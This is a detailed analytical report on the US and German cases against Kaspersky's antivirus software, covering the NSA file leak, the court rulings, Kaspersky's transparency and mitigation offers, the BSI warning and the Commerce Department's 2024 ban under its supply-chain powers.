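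On 1 December Nghia Hoang Pho, a former developer in the NSA's elite hacking unit, pleaded guilty to keeping classified documents at home. An unnamed intelligence official told Reuters reporters Volz and Walcott that Pho was the person in the Kaspersky stories, although the Journal had described that person as a contractor and Pho was an NSA employee. The court papers seemed to mention neither Kaspersky nor Russian intelligence.

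A judge later sentenced Pho to five and a half years in prison. In the Justice Department's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison for Willful Retention*, prosecutors said Pho's conduct had forced the NSA to abandon important initiatives, but again they did not mention Kaspersky. The case confirms that an NSA developer took secret files home, but the claim that Russia stole them with Kaspersky's help still depends on anonymous officials.

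### The Israeli intrusion

Five days after the Journal's story, the New York Times reported that American officials had apparently learned about the problem from Israeli intelligence, which had broken into Kaspersky's network in 2014. There, the Israelis watched Russian government hackers use Kaspersky's access to search computers around the world for the code names of American intelligence programmes and send what they found to Russian intelligence. Israel gave the NSA screenshots and other documents, and the directive was largely a response to what Israel had learned.

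If this account is right, it is evidence of actual misuse, which the arguments about access and Russian law could not provide. But the reporters wrote that it was unclear whether Eugene Kaspersky or the company's employees had taken part. Russian hackers might have broken into Kaspersky as the Israelis had, or Russian intelligence might have placed someone inside the company without its executives' knowledge. Who was responsible hardly matters to an agency with secrets on its computers, though it matters a great deal in judging whether Kaspersky behaved dishonestly.

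The public cannot easily test the story, because the people who described the screenshots did so anonymously and the NSA, the White House and the Israeli embassy all declined to comment. The claim that Israel was inside Kaspersky's network has independent support. Kaspersky had announced in June 2015 that sophisticated intruders had spent months in its network. It did not name Israel, but it linked the attack to earlier malware that researchers had attributed to the countries behind Stuxnet, the joint American and Israeli sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme. The announcement does not show what the Israelis saw in the network.

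### Kaspersky's version

Kaspersky denied helping any government spy and searched its records for the incident. It published the results in November 2017 as *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident*. Equation was the company's name for a hacking group that outsiders widely identified with the NSA.

According to Kaspersky, its analysts were already investigating the Equation group in 2014 and had written signatures to detect the group's malware. On 11 September that year, one of its home products detected some of this malware on a computer in or near Baltimore. Kaspersky Lab's *Preliminary results of the internal investigation into alleged incident* states that the user had turned on automatic submission of new malware samples. Over about two months, the software detected 37 different files there, some apparently on removable drives the user had plugged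 in.

One detected file was a compressed archive, which the software uploaded whole because some of its contents matched the signatures. An analyst opened it and found malware, what looked like the malware's source code, and four Word documents with classification markings. The analyst told Eugene Kaspersky, who ordered the archive deleted. The company kept only the malware binaries, which it could use to improve its customers' protection. It said it had found no sign that the archive had left its network.

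The company offered another explanation for how Russian hackers, or anyone else, might have obtained the files. On 4 October 2014 the same user installed a pirated copy of Microsoft Office that contained a backdoor. Kaspersky said the user must have switched off the antivirus software to run it, because the software would otherwise have blocked it. The computer produced 121 other malware alerts over two months, so its owner was clearly careless, and several intruders could have had access to it.

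The two sides agree on more than their public statements might suggest. Krebs on Security (2017), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, compared their accounts when Pho pleaded guilty. In both accounts, Kaspersky's software was running on a home computer that held secret NSA material, and it detected NSA hacking tools there. Kaspersky also admitted that the software had copied classified documents to the company. The two sides disagree about whether Russian intelligence then got the files, and whether it got them through Kaspersky. The Journal also placed the theft in 2015, while Kaspersky thought the newspaper's sources had mixed up their dates.

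Kaspersky's account is detailed and plausible, but the company was investigating itself using records that only it held. Its statement that it found no sign of the files leaving its network is less reassuring because, by its own account, intruders had once gone undetected there for months, and the Israeli break-in began in the same year as the upload.

Kaspersky gave a better answer to the claim that its software had searched customers' computers for secret files. It argued that competitors and independent researchers regularly analyze its signatures, so somebody would have noticed one that looked for American code names. Its own search found no signatures based on classification markings. It did find a 2015 signature that looked for words such as "secret", which an analyst had written to catch malware that searched for files with such names. Kaspersky suggested that a spy watching the analyst's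 screen could have misunderstood it. That might explain a misleading screenshot, but not the reported transfer of files to Russian intelligence. An intruder could also have searched files that Kaspersky had already collected, which would not have required a new signature.

Even if Kaspersky's account is entirely true, its ordinary antivirus software copied secret American documents from a private computer to the company in Moscow, and their safety then depended on Eugene Kaspersky's decision about what to do with them. The incident is strong evidence of the risk DHS described, but much weaker evidence that the company worked for Russian intelligence.

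Little public evidence has emerged since to settle the matter. A US intelligence assessment, CTIIC's *Kaspersky Lab Products Expose US Users’ Data to Russian Intelligence Collection* (2023), stated that Russian intelligence "can access" users' data because of Russian law and Kaspersky's ties to the state, which is again a claim about capability. CNA, an American research organisation, still described the theft of secrets through Kaspersky's software as an allegation in its study of Russian security companies (2025).

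### Why the government did not have to prove guilt

Kaspersky sued over the directive in December 2017 and over section 1634 two months later. In its complaint against the law, Kaspersky Lab (2018), the company pointed out that no court had ever convicted it or ruled against it. The company also said DHS officials had told Congress there was no conclusive evidence that Kaspersky had ever helped anyone breach government systems.

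Kaspersky argued that section 1634 was a bill of attainder, a law that declares a particular person or group guilty and punishes them without a trial. English parliaments used such bills to sentence named people to death, and the US Constitution forbids them. American courts have since applied the ban to other punishments. For example, they struck down a 1940s law that cut off the pay of three federal employees whom Congress suspected of subversion. Kaspersky said Congress had similarly branded it disloyal.

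The district court dismissed the claim in May 2018. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the dismissal that November, with Judge Tatel (2018) writing the opinion in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*. A bill of attainder must both single someone out and punish them. Section 1634 named Kaspersky, so the government conceded that it singled the company out. The appeals court therefore had to decide whether the ban was a punishment.

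To decide whether a law is a punishment, courts ask whether it resembles punishments that legislatures have imposed in the past, whether it reasonably serves some other purpose, and whether lawmakers showed that they meant to punish. The question about purpose usually matters most. A court identifies the law's stated purpose and asks whether the burden it imposes is so excessive that this purpose looks like a pretence. An imperfect fit between the burden and the purpose is not enough to make the law a punishment.

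Tatel easily found a legitimate purpose for the ban, since federal computers needed protection and experts had warned Congress that Russia could reach them through Kaspersky. He held that Congress could act without being sure that the software would ever cause harm. There was a "not insignificant probability" of an intrusion that could do great damage, and he found that removing the software was a reasonable response.

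The lack of any finding of guilt did not help Kaspersky, although it would have been decisive in a criminal trial. The District Court treated it as one more sign that Congress was trying to prevent harm and had not punished anyone. A law declaring that Kaspersky had spied for Russia would have looked more like a bill of attainder.

Kaspersky suggested that Congress could instead have set an expiry date for the ban, lifted it if the company stopped operating in Russia, or left the matter to the debarment procedure. Tatel replied that some of these options would protect the government less well and that others would barely help Kaspersky. His answer on expiry seems a little hasty, because Congress could have renewed an expiring ban. But the court was looking only for signs that Congress had used security as an excuse to punish, so the ban did not have to be the best possible policy.

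The company also complained that other security firms operated in Russia and had not been banned. Tatel answered that the experts had warned Congress specifically about Kaspersky, and that Congress could deal with the most urgent threat first. The company also lost on the other two questions. Kaspersky could still sell its products to everyone else, so the ban was not comparable to excluding a person from a profession, and a damaged reputation costs a company money but doesn't cause it the distress a person would feel. As evidence of lawmakers' motives, Kaspersky could cite only a few public remarks by Shaheen, which Tatel read as concern for security.

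Neither court decided whether the allegations were true. Kaspersky lost its appeal even though the judges had to accept the facts in its complaint for the purposes of the ruling. They used the records of congressional hearings only to establish what Congress had heard. The courts dismissed the lawsuit over the directive without examining DHS's evidence, because cancelling the directive would have achieved nothing while the broader law remained in force.

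Tatel compared section 1634 to "a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere" and emphasised that private companies and individuals could still buy Kaspersky's products. The Commerce Department banned sales of those products throughout the United States in 2024.

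## Kaspersky's offer of code review and why it was refused

In 2018 Kaspersky launched its Global Transparency Initiative, inviting outsiders to examine its products. Under the initiative, it moved some of its data processing to Switzerland, opened centres where governments and customers could read its source code, and hired outside auditors. In January 2024 it offered the US Commerce Department much more, including an outside reviewer who could stop any update before it reached an American computer. By then Germany's cybersecurity agency had been warning the public against Kaspersky's antivirus software for almost two years. The Department rejected the offer and banned Kaspersky's products later that year.

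### The move to Switzerland

Kaspersky's software sends suspicious files back to the company for analysis, which is how secret NSA documents reached Moscow in 2014. Under the initiative, Kaspersky moved the processing of many such files to Zurich, starting with those from European users in 2018. By November 2020 it had added users in the United States, Canada and much of the Asia-Pacific region, and in March 2022 it added those in Latin America and the Middle East.

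According to Kaspersky, the move covered the part of its data-processing infrastructure that handles malicious and suspicious files. Much of the company's software development stayed in Russia. A server's location also matters less than who can log in to it, because an engineer in Moscow with the right permissions could read a file stored in Zurich.

An outage in October 2026 raised new doubts about how much Kaspersky still depends on Russia. Customers around the world lost access to its account portal, password manager, parental controls and VPN (a service that hides a user's internet traffic). WinFuture's *Probleme mit Kaspersky-Diensten nach Drohnenangriffen in Russland* (2026) reports that the trouble began about when Ukrainian drones struck data centres in Russia and disrupted the internet company Yandex. *Kaspersky's VPN and password manager went dark for days worldwide* (Amir, 2026)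 reports that the outage lasted several days and that Kaspersky blamed technical issues. Nobody has officially confirmed a link to the drones.

Even a confirmed link would not show that Kaspersky had broken its promise, which covered suspicious files and not password managers. The company said its antivirus software kept working and receiving updates throughout.

### What a visitor can check

Kaspersky's *WE PUT YOUR PRIVACY AND DATA SECURITY FIRST* lists 13 review centres, which the company calls Transparency Centers. Four are in western Europe (Zurich, Madrid, Rome and Utrecht) and four in East and South-East Asia (Tokyo, Seoul, Singapore and Kuala Lumpur). The others are in Istanbul, Riyadh, Kigali, São Paulo and Bogotá. Kaspersky opened another in Woburn, Massachusetts, in 2022 but has since closed it.

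Visitors can read the source code, every version of the software updates, and the detection rules that determine which files the software treats as suspicious. In 2017 Kaspersky's software was alleged to have searched customers' computers for American code names, and a visitor can look for a rule that does so. Visitors can also compile the source code and compare the result with the released product, a check that reproducible builds make possible. Since July 2023 the offer has covered all products that customers run on their own machines. Before that, Kaspersky showed only the code of its main products.

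Not every centre offers all of this. When Kaspersky opened the centres in Rome and Utrecht, it offered visitors there only a briefing on how it develops software and handles data. The company also decides who gets in. It welcomes business customers and government bodies responsible for cybersecurity, but reserves the right to refuse a request on security grounds. It was still only considering whether to admit academics, journalists and independent security experts. It will never admit an intelligence or law enforcement agency that can carry out offensive hacking. On its face, this rule excludes the NSA, whose specialists would be among the people most likely to find a subtle backdoor. (They would also be among the people most likely to exploit one, so Kaspersky's caution is understandable.)

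A more basic limit is that reviewers at the centres can see what the software does but not what Kaspersky's staff do with the files it collects. By Kaspersky's account, the software was working as designed when it copied the NSA documents in 2014. An inspector who had read all its code that summer would have found an ordinary antivirus program. Inspections also go out of date quickly, since Kaspersky can change its detection rules daily.

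### Audits and a favourable study

Kaspersky has also paid for outside audits, including SOC 2 audits, in which an accounting firm examines a company's internal controls. The latest covered how Kaspersky developed and released its antivirus databases for Windows and Unix systems from August 2024 to July 2025. The auditors concluded that the process was secure against tampering, according to *Kaspersky-Warnung*, a collection of letters to German officials and politicians from Michels, the company's head of European public affairs.

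The audit is useful evidence that Kaspersky could stop a rogue employee or an intruder from tampering with its antivirus databases. But it tested whether the company could prevent *unauthorised* changes, and an order from the FSB would probably go to the managers who authorise changes. The audit also didn't cover the rest of the antivirus program.

The other main audit, under the ISO 27001 standard for information security, covers how Kaspersky transmits and stores the files and statistics its software collects. Kaspersky says the certificate is valid for data centres in Zurich, Frankfurt, Toronto and Moscow. In a January 2026 letter to the German agency about the company's recertification, Michels listed Frankfurt, Zurich, Toronto and Schlieren, a town near Zurich, but not Moscow.

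Kaspersky also publishes how many requests it receives from governments. It reported 42 in the first half of 2025, all from Russia and Brazil, and said that all were for technical information and none for personal data. In the first half of 2022, about a tenth of the 89 requests it received were for user data, and it said it refused all of those. These figures are reassuring if complete, but outsiders cannot tell whether they leave out any secret orders.

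In January 2026 Kaspersky (2026) publicised a study comparing 14 security companies on their openness. Only three, including Kaspersky, let customers visit review centres, and Kaspersky's centres offered the most. The company said it met or exceeded industry benchmarks in 57 of 60 categories, more than any other company in the study.

The Tyrol Chamber of Commerce in Austria commissioned *Transparency Review and Accountability in Cyber Security*. The business school MCI and a law firm carried out the study with AV-Comparatives, a laboratory that tests antivirus products. Peter Stelzhammer, who wrote the foreword, co-founded AV-Comparatives and belongs to the chamber's group of IT security experts. The chamber and the laboratory were therefore not entirely separate, though this doesn't show that anyone favoured Kaspersky.

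The figure of 57 out of 60 should be treated with some caution because it counts all categories equally. *Protection beyond detection*, Kaspersky's own paper about the study, gives no overall rating because, according to its notes on method, different categories matter to different organisations. The study is good evidence that Kaspersky is more open than most of its competitors, but a supplier can be very open and still be subject to Russian law.

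### The plan offered in January 2024

The Commerce Department told Kaspersky in October 2023 that it intended to ban the company's products. Kaspersky sent a written response on 3 January 2024 and added details on 12 January at the Department's request. It proposed mitigation, meaning conditions that would reduce the risk enough to make a ban unnecessary.

Kaspersky describes the plan in *A shield of trust*. The company would have stored and processed American users' data in the United States or a closely allied country, under the control of people subject to local law. Technical controls would have restricted access by staff elsewhere, and local teams would have analysed malware and written detection rules. Kaspersky said it already had a similar arrangement for one of its services in Saudi Arabia. An outside reviewer would also have checked that the data Kaspersky collected contained no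 protected personal information and that the company used it only to detect threats.

The most ambitious part concerned updates. An independent organisation, reporting to a regulator, would have checked them before customers received them. In the strictest version this would have worked as follows:

1. Kaspersky's engineers write an update and send it to the reviewer, who can also see the product's entire source code and its history.
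2. The reviewer examines the update. Nothing reaches customers in the meantime, and the reviewer can block it altogether.
3. The reviewer compiles the code independently, using a copy of Kaspersky's build system, and compares the result with the version that Kaspersky intends to ship.
4. The reviewer adds a digital signature to the approved update, so that anyone can tell if it has changed since the review.

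This reviewer would have checked every change for as long as Kaspersky sold the product, which goes well beyond what the review centres offer. A visitor to a centre sees the product only as it is on the day of the visit.

### The Department's objections

The Department explained its refusal in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024), which imposed the ban. Its published reasons fall into four groups, and some are much stronger objections to the plan than others.

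One objection was that staff outside the United States, including in Russia, would keep "logical access", the ability to reach a system over a network. The Department said that changing Kaspersky's American operations and staffing would do little good unless the company also cut their ties to its foreign operations. If Kaspersky's description of its plan is accurate, the access controls would have met this objection at least for stored data. But engineers in Russia would still have written software that runs with full access to the customer's computer. They would not have needed to log in to anything in America if they could get a harmful update past the reviewer.

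The Department also pointed out that Kaspersky's leaders could change its data security policies at will. This was a strong objection to the company's claim that its staff in Russia could see only aggregated or non-identifying data, because that protection depended on internal rules. It is a weaker objection to the plan, because a reviewer reporting to a regulator would notice if Kaspersky stopped cooperating.

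The Department added that engineers could bypass the policies by building vulnerabilities into the source code, and that most of the design work happened outside the United States. The reviewer would have had to recognise a deliberate weakness disguised as an ordinary bug in someone else's large program, while customers waited for protection against new malware. Planted weaknesses are easy to miss, and Honeywell had failed to notice the backdoor planted in Multics.

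A third objection was that Kaspersky could withhold updates. It could delay a new detection rule, or keep it from selected customers, and leave them exposed to hackers who knew about the gap. A reviewer with the power to block updates couldn't prevent this, because there would be no update to review. Local analysts writing their own rules would have reduced the danger, but they would not necessarily have known what their colleagues in Moscow had discovered, so the plan leaves this objection largely unanswered.

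Finally, Kaspersky could help Russian hackers without sending any malicious code. Its software reports which programs and versions a computer is running, and its researchers often learn about security flaws before the public does. Someone with both kinds of information would have a list of vulnerable computers and a way to break into them. Local storage and access controls could have kept the list out of Moscow if they worked. The review of collected data would have helped less, because an antivirus company has legitimate reasons to know what software a computer runs. The plan also would not have stopped researchers in Russia from learning about flaws in other companies' products, or the FSB from asking them about those flaws.

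The plan therefore did most to make Kaspersky's software checkable and to limit the company's access to American data. Under the plan, Russia could still give orders to Kaspersky's management and engineers, and the company did not dispute that it had to comply with FSB requests.

The Department also faulted some of the measures for not being "completely effective", a standard that almost no security measure could meet. It would have been fairer to ask how much risk remained and whether it was worth accepting. The Department did find the remaining risk unacceptable, but it published little to show how it had weighed that risk.

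### Whether the Department ignored the plan

A month after the decision, Kaspersky complained that its proposal had been "simply ignored". It also said the Department seemed to have examined the plan to find an excuse to reject it. The Department's account doesn't support the first complaint. Officials heard Kaspersky's case in December 2023, asked for more information six days after receiving its written response, and gave reasons for finding each group of measures insufficient.

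The second complaint is harder to assess because the Department put its detailed answers in Appendix A, which is confidential because it contains business information. The public document mentions only "technical and operational mitigation measures" and does not discuss a reviewer who could block and sign updates. Officials may have thought the reviewer would miss too much or work too slowly. They may also have been considering a weaker offer, since Kaspersky's published description includes versions in which the reviewer could not block anything or would check only some updates.

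Outsiders know roughly why the Department distrusted Kaspersky, but not why it thought the strictest form of review would fail. This leaves other suppliers unsure whether any version of the plan could have succeeded. The remark about cutting ties with foreign operations suggests that the Department wanted a separation that Kaspersky's plan did not offer.

### Germany's warning

Germany reached a similar judgment but chose a much milder remedy. On 15 March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) advised people to replace Kaspersky's antivirus software. It had never before issued a public warning about a manufacturer's whole product range. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2022) noted that the BSI gave this advice without proof of a concrete threat from the products.

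In its 2022 warning, *Virenschutzsoftware des Herstellers Kaspersky*, the BSI rated the risk as high, the fourth level on its scale. It said that antivirus software needs a lasting, encrypted connection that nobody can check. It also warned that a Russian manufacturer could attack its customers willingly or under compulsion, or that somebody could spy on the manufacturer or use it as a tool without its knowledge.

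Kaspersky's initiative did not remove these concerns. By March 2022, files from European users were already going to Zurich, and visitors could read the company's code. But a code review could not settle what worried the BSI, which was what might later come through the connection in wartime and whether the manufacturer could still act freely.

In its warning, the BSI told users to assess their own situation and keep their existing protection until they had a replacement. It did not ban the software, and it made no statement about Kaspersky's other products.

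### The German court rulings

On 21 March, Kaspersky's German subsidiary asked the Administrative Court in Cologne for an emergency order against the warning. The court refused on 1 April, and the Higher Administrative Court in Münster dismissed the company's appeal on 28 April. BornCity's *OLG court ruling* quotes the Münster decision in translation. The Münster judges held that the warning was lawful and proportionate, and that the BSI had issued it to reduce the risk of attacks, not for political reasons. They also considered the warning suitably restrained because it recommended replacing Kaspersky's software only after users had assessed their own risk.

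These rulings are weaker evidence about Kaspersky than they might seem, because both came from urgent proceedings, which allow only a summary examination of a case. Kaspersky then complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which on 2 June 2022 refused to hear the case. The BVerfG's *Nichtannahmebeschluss* (2022) explains that the company first had to pursue a full case in the ordinary courts. In early 2026 the Cologne court knew of no such case, according to heise online's *Kaspersky*. No German court has therefore fully examined the evidence, partly because Kaspersky hasn't pursued a full case.

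### The warning in 2026

A new German law gave Kaspersky another argument by requiring the BSI to remove a warning after six months unless sufficient indications of a danger remain. In January 2026 Michels demanded that the agency withdraw its warning, arguing that in almost four years, even in wartime, no security incident involving Kaspersky's antivirus software had confirmed the agency's fears. The letters also mentioned that Spain's national cryptology centre had listed some of the company's business products at its high security level.

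Kaspersky used a freedom of information request to obtain minutes of a meeting of the BSI's leadership on 8 December 2025, and Michels quoted extracts from them. According to these extracts, one department head said that withdrawing the warning would raise doubts for no reason, and that it should stay because the facts hadn't changed. The vice-president agreed. Kaspersky said that the department responsible for the warning had recommended removing it and that the agency's lawyers had pointed out the risk of a lawsuit. If so, the agency's staff disagreed, though the extracts come from Kaspersky, which wants the warning withdrawn.

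The BSI told heise online in February that it was keeping the warning and that its reasons had not changed. The warning was still in place in October.

Kaspersky treats four years without incidents as evidence that its safeguards work, but the BSI disagrees. If Russia were saving its access for a crisis, there would be no incidents until the crisis came, so a clean record is weak evidence against the danger the BSI described. The agency's reasoning leaves Kaspersky in an awkward position, though. If the danger comes from Russian law and the war, Kaspersky can't end the warning without moving out of Russia's reach, and a rule that warnings expire after six months makes little difference.

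The warning was expensive for Kaspersky even without a ban. Its German business shrank by about 80% and its Ingolstadt office went from roughly 100 employees to 60, according to a Der Spiegel report summarised in bne IntelliNews' *Russia's Kaspersky fights Western sanctions* (2026). Kaspersky has said it could claim damages in the high hundreds of millions of euros.

Kaspersky has also lobbied to limit the BSI's power to issue warnings. Its entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Konkretisierung der Rolle des BSI sowie der Warnbefugnis des BSI* (2024), proposes allowing warnings only about vulnerabilities that a software patch can fix. That would have ruled out the 2022 warning, which concerned Kaspersky's reliability and its exposure to pressure from the Russian government.

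## The Commerce Department's supply-chain power and the 2024 Kaspersky ban

Germany's warning left customers free to keep using Kaspersky's software, but the US Commerce Department can forbid a foreign technology company to do business with anyone in the United States. The Department got this power from an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2019, and first used it to ban a company, Kaspersky, in June 2024.

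Earlier American measures had only stopped the government from using Kaspersky's products. A committee could review foreign investments in American businesses, but it had no authority over private companies' purchases of foreign software. The law firm Covington describes the 2019 order as a response to this gap.

### Executive Order 13873

The order relies on a law that lets a president who has declared a national emergency block transactions involving foreign property. Trump declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' exploitation of American information and communications technology and services, or ICTS. The president must renew the emergency each year to keep it in force, and presidents have done so every year, most recently in May 2026.

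The text in the Federal Register (2019) prohibits any transaction that the Secretary of Commerce, after consulting other departments, finds to meet two conditions. A company that a foreign adversary owns or controls, or that is "subject to the jurisdiction or direction of" one, must have designed, made or supplied the technology. The transaction must also pose at least one of these risks:

- an undue risk of sabotage or subversion of ICTS in the United States
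- an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy
- some other unacceptable risk to national security or to the safety of Americans

A foreign adversary is a foreign government or person that the Secretary determines has seriously harmed American security, either over a long period or in serious individual instances. In January 2025 the list consisted of China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. A software company based in Moscow or Shenzhen meets the order's first condition even if the company itself has done nothing wrong.

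The order defines neither "undue" nor "unacceptable". Under the Department's regulations, officials consider whether the threat is persistent, what kind of vulnerability the transaction creates and whether it could be mitigated. They still have a lot of discretion, especially since almost any security worry could fit the last item on the list of risks.

The Department published those regulations on 19 January 2021, the day before Trump's first term ended, as part 7 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They are now in part 791, and a revised version took effect in February 2025. The regulations define an ICTS transaction as acquiring, importing, transferring, installing, dealing in or using the technology. The definition also covers continuing activities such as software updates, data transmission and hosting apps for download. The Department can therefore stop updates to products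 that customers already own, as well as new sales.

The Department can review a transaction only if it was under way on or after 19 January 2021 and falls under American jurisdiction. The transaction must also involve a listed type of technology, such as products used in critical infrastructure or products that handle sensitive personal data. Finally, a foreign country or citizen must have an interest in property involved in the transaction. Kaspersky easily met that condition because a Russian company owned the rights to its software. It is less clear how the condition applies to AI model weights that a developer gives away.

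### From referral to ban

The procedure has several stages, and Kaspersky's case took almost three years to go through them:

| Stage | What happens | Kaspersky's case |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | Another agency asks for a review, or the Department starts one itself | The Justice Department asked on 25 August 2021 |
| Initial review | Officials check that the regulations cover the transactions, gather evidence and assess the risk | The Department issued a subpoena on 25 May 2022 and met Kaspersky that July and September |
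| First consultation | The Department consults nine federal agencies | Completed before October 2023 |
| Initial determination | The Department tells the company what it proposes and why | Kaspersky received it on 5 October 2023 |
| Response | The company can dispute the case and propose mitigation | Kaspersky replied on 3 and 12 January 2024 |
| Second consultation | All nine agencies must agree before the Department can impose a ban | Completed before June 2024 |
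| Final determination | The Secretary announces the decision | Secretary Gina Raimondo signed the ban on 14 June 2024, and the Department announced it on 20 June |

Because all nine agencies must agree, it is harder for one overzealous department to ban a company. But the Commerce Department investigated Kaspersky, proposed the ban and ruled on the company's objections, and nobody outside the government took part in the decision.

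A company may not learn that it is under review until it receives a subpoena, as seems to have happened to Kaspersky. Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Issues First-Ever ICTS "Final Determination" Banning Kaspersky Cybersecurity Products* adds that the Department once promised a process for approving transactions in advance but had not created one by 2024. Because the test is so vague, a supplier could struggle to tell beforehand whether its products would pass.

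According to the final determination from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that handled the case, officials used Kaspersky's own documents, unclassified information from other agencies and public sources. They therefore did not claim to base the ban on secret intelligence, though their detailed replies to Kaspersky remain confidential.

### The three findings

The Department found that Kaspersky was subject to Russian jurisdiction. The company's founder and majority owner lived in Russia, and much of its software development took place there. Its American subsidiary belonged to a British company headquartered in Moscow. The Department concluded that the Russian government could order Kaspersky to help it, citing the report Peter Maggs wrote for the 2017 directive.

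The Commerce Department also found that Russia could use the software to collect sensitive data about Americans. The Department was concerned about the deep access that any antivirus program has, and about the Kaspersky Security Network, the cloud service that receives reports from participating computers. It said these reports could help Russia collect a user's location, account names, running programs and some of the websites they had visited. It also pointed to a feature for finding lost phones that could switch on the camera.

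The Department did not accept Kaspersky's assurance that its staff in Russia saw only anonymous data, partly because the company's licence agreements allowed it to collect device identifiers, locations and details of installed software, which together could identify a device's owner.

Finally, the Commerce Department found that Kaspersky could install malicious software on customers' computers or withhold the updates that protected them. DHS had warned about malicious updates in 2017. Commerce stressed that Kaspersky could also do harm without sending malicious code, by giving Russian hackers information about its customers' devices.

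These findings describe what Kaspersky or the Russian government "could" do, and the Department didn't allege in any of them that the company had attacked a customer. As evidence of Russia's intentions, the Department cited American charges from 2020 that six Russian military intelligence officers had spread destructive malware, but it didn't link that case to Kaspersky. The published determination doesn't mention the NSA files that reached Kaspersky in 2014, although they would have illustrated the second finding.

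The Department also considered the quality of Kaspersky's products irrelevant; what mattered was "whether they can be used strategically to cause harm". This is reasonable up to a point. If hundreds of thousands of people use Kaspersky, Russia gains a possible way into all of their computers at once, and no individual customer has much reason to take that into account. A dentist in Ohio, for example, is much more likely to be attacked by ordinary criminals than by the FSB, and might well be safer with Kaspersky than with a worse antivirus program.

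On the day it announced the ban, the Department also added three Kaspersky companies to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies named on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024) gave the reason as their "cooperation with Russian military and intelligence authorities", which it said served Moscow's goals in cyber intelligence. This was a more direct accusation, about what Kaspersky had done, but the announcement gave no details. "Cooperation" could mean anything from sharing malware research to helping spies read customers' files.

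Raimondo also went further than the findings when she said that Russia had shown the "capability and intent to exploit Russian companies, like Kaspersky Lab". Someone who heard only that remark might think the investigation had caught Russia using Kaspersky against Americans.

### What the ban covered

From 20 July 2024, Kaspersky could not make new agreements to supply Americans with its cybersecurity products. From 29 September, it could no longer send them updates or run the Kaspersky Security Network on their computers, and nobody could resell its software in the United States. Existing customers had about 100 days from the announcement to find a replacement. The ban applied to American citizens and businesses anywhere in the world, including American companies' offices abroad.

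The ban also covered other companies' products that contained Kaspersky's code, including ones sold under a different brand. The Department considered these especially risky because buyers might not know where the code came from.

Kaspersky could still sell threat reports, training and advice, as long as these were purely informational or educational. This makes sense, because reading a report on hackers gives Kaspersky no access to the reader's computer.

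Customers who kept the software faced no penalty. Anyone who helped Kaspersky evade the ban could face a civil fine of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Deliberate violations could lead to a criminal fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

The Department didn't have to make anyone uninstall the software, since antivirus software quickly loses its value without updates. But the Department had objected that Kaspersky might leave customers exposed by withholding updates, and it then ordered the company to stop sending updates to any American customer. Customers did have time to switch, which they would not have had if Kaspersky had secretly withheld an update. Those who missed or ignored the announcement were left with a program that still had full access to their computers and protected them less each week.

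### The connected-vehicle rule

The Department can also restrict a whole class of products without investigating each company. It did this in January 2025 with a rule on connected vehicles, meaning cars that communicate through mobile networks, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or satellites.

The Department began in March 2024 by asking the public about six kinds of car technology, including battery management and driver assistance. Many respondents asked for a narrower scope. The Department chose two kinds: systems that connect a car to the outside world and systems that let it drive itself. The rule restricts both hardware and software for connectivity from companies with links to China or Russia. For automated driving, it restricts only their software.

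The reasoning resembled that in the Kaspersky case. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), China and Russia could compel carmakers and their suppliers to help them steal data from American cars or control the cars remotely. The Department also noted that China had already placed malware in American critical infrastructure. That is evidence of what the Chinese government is willing to do, but it doesn't show that any carmaker had helped.

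The software restrictions took effect on 17 March 2026, starting with 2027 models, and the hardware restrictions will start with 2030 models. Both apply only to passenger vehicles, because the Department left commercial ones for a separate rule. NAM's *Biden Administration Bans “Nearly All” Chinese Vehicles*, from the main American manufacturers' association, explains that the final rule exempts technology developed before 17 March 2026 unless someone substantially modifies it later. The exemption was a concession to manufacturers, who would otherwise have had to replace a lot of existing code. It also makes the rule stricter about code that a Chinese supplier is still changing than about unchanged code.

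The rule also covered some American brands. Ford had to ask for permission to keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus, an SUV it builds in China, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026). Other carmakers made similar requests for models that had been sold in the United States for years.

Carmakers can apply for a specific authorisation, which may come with conditions, or rely on a general one that the Department has issued for everyone in a particular situation. In June 2026 the Department amended one general authorisation and issued another. The vehicle rule therefore has a permanent procedure for requests like Kaspersky's unsuccessful one to stay on the market under conditions.

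### The power in late 2026

The vehicle rule was the last major restriction the Department imposed under the 2019 order. In 2024 its ICTS office listed 16 technology areas it might regulate, including robotics, energy and cloud computing. But as of August 2026 it had added no restrictions since Trump returned to office, according to Law360's *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* (2026). The administration had stopped work on a rule for drones, and the ICTS office's leaders had left.

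The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and telecommunications, has taken over much of this work. It keeps a Covered List of equipment and services that national security officials consider dangerous, and Kaspersky's products have been on it since March 2022. Most devices that emit radio signals need FCC approval before they can be sold in the United States, and new devices on the list can't get it. Because wireless connections are now so common, the FCC has influence over a huge range of products.

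The list used to consist mainly of particular companies' products. In December 2025 the FCC added all new foreign-made drones, and in 2026 it added foreign-made consumer routers, power inverters and advanced robotic devices. These categories include products from friendly countries, so a router made in Sweden would be on the list even if it had no connection to a Chinese or Russian company.

Manufacturers can ask the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) or DHS to exempt their routers temporarily. According to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026), applicants have to disclose who owns them, where their parts come from and who controls their software updates, all of which bear on security. They also have to submit a plan for making routers in the United States. Making them there might help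 American industry and reduce dependence on foreign factories, but it doesn't make a router already on sale any safer.

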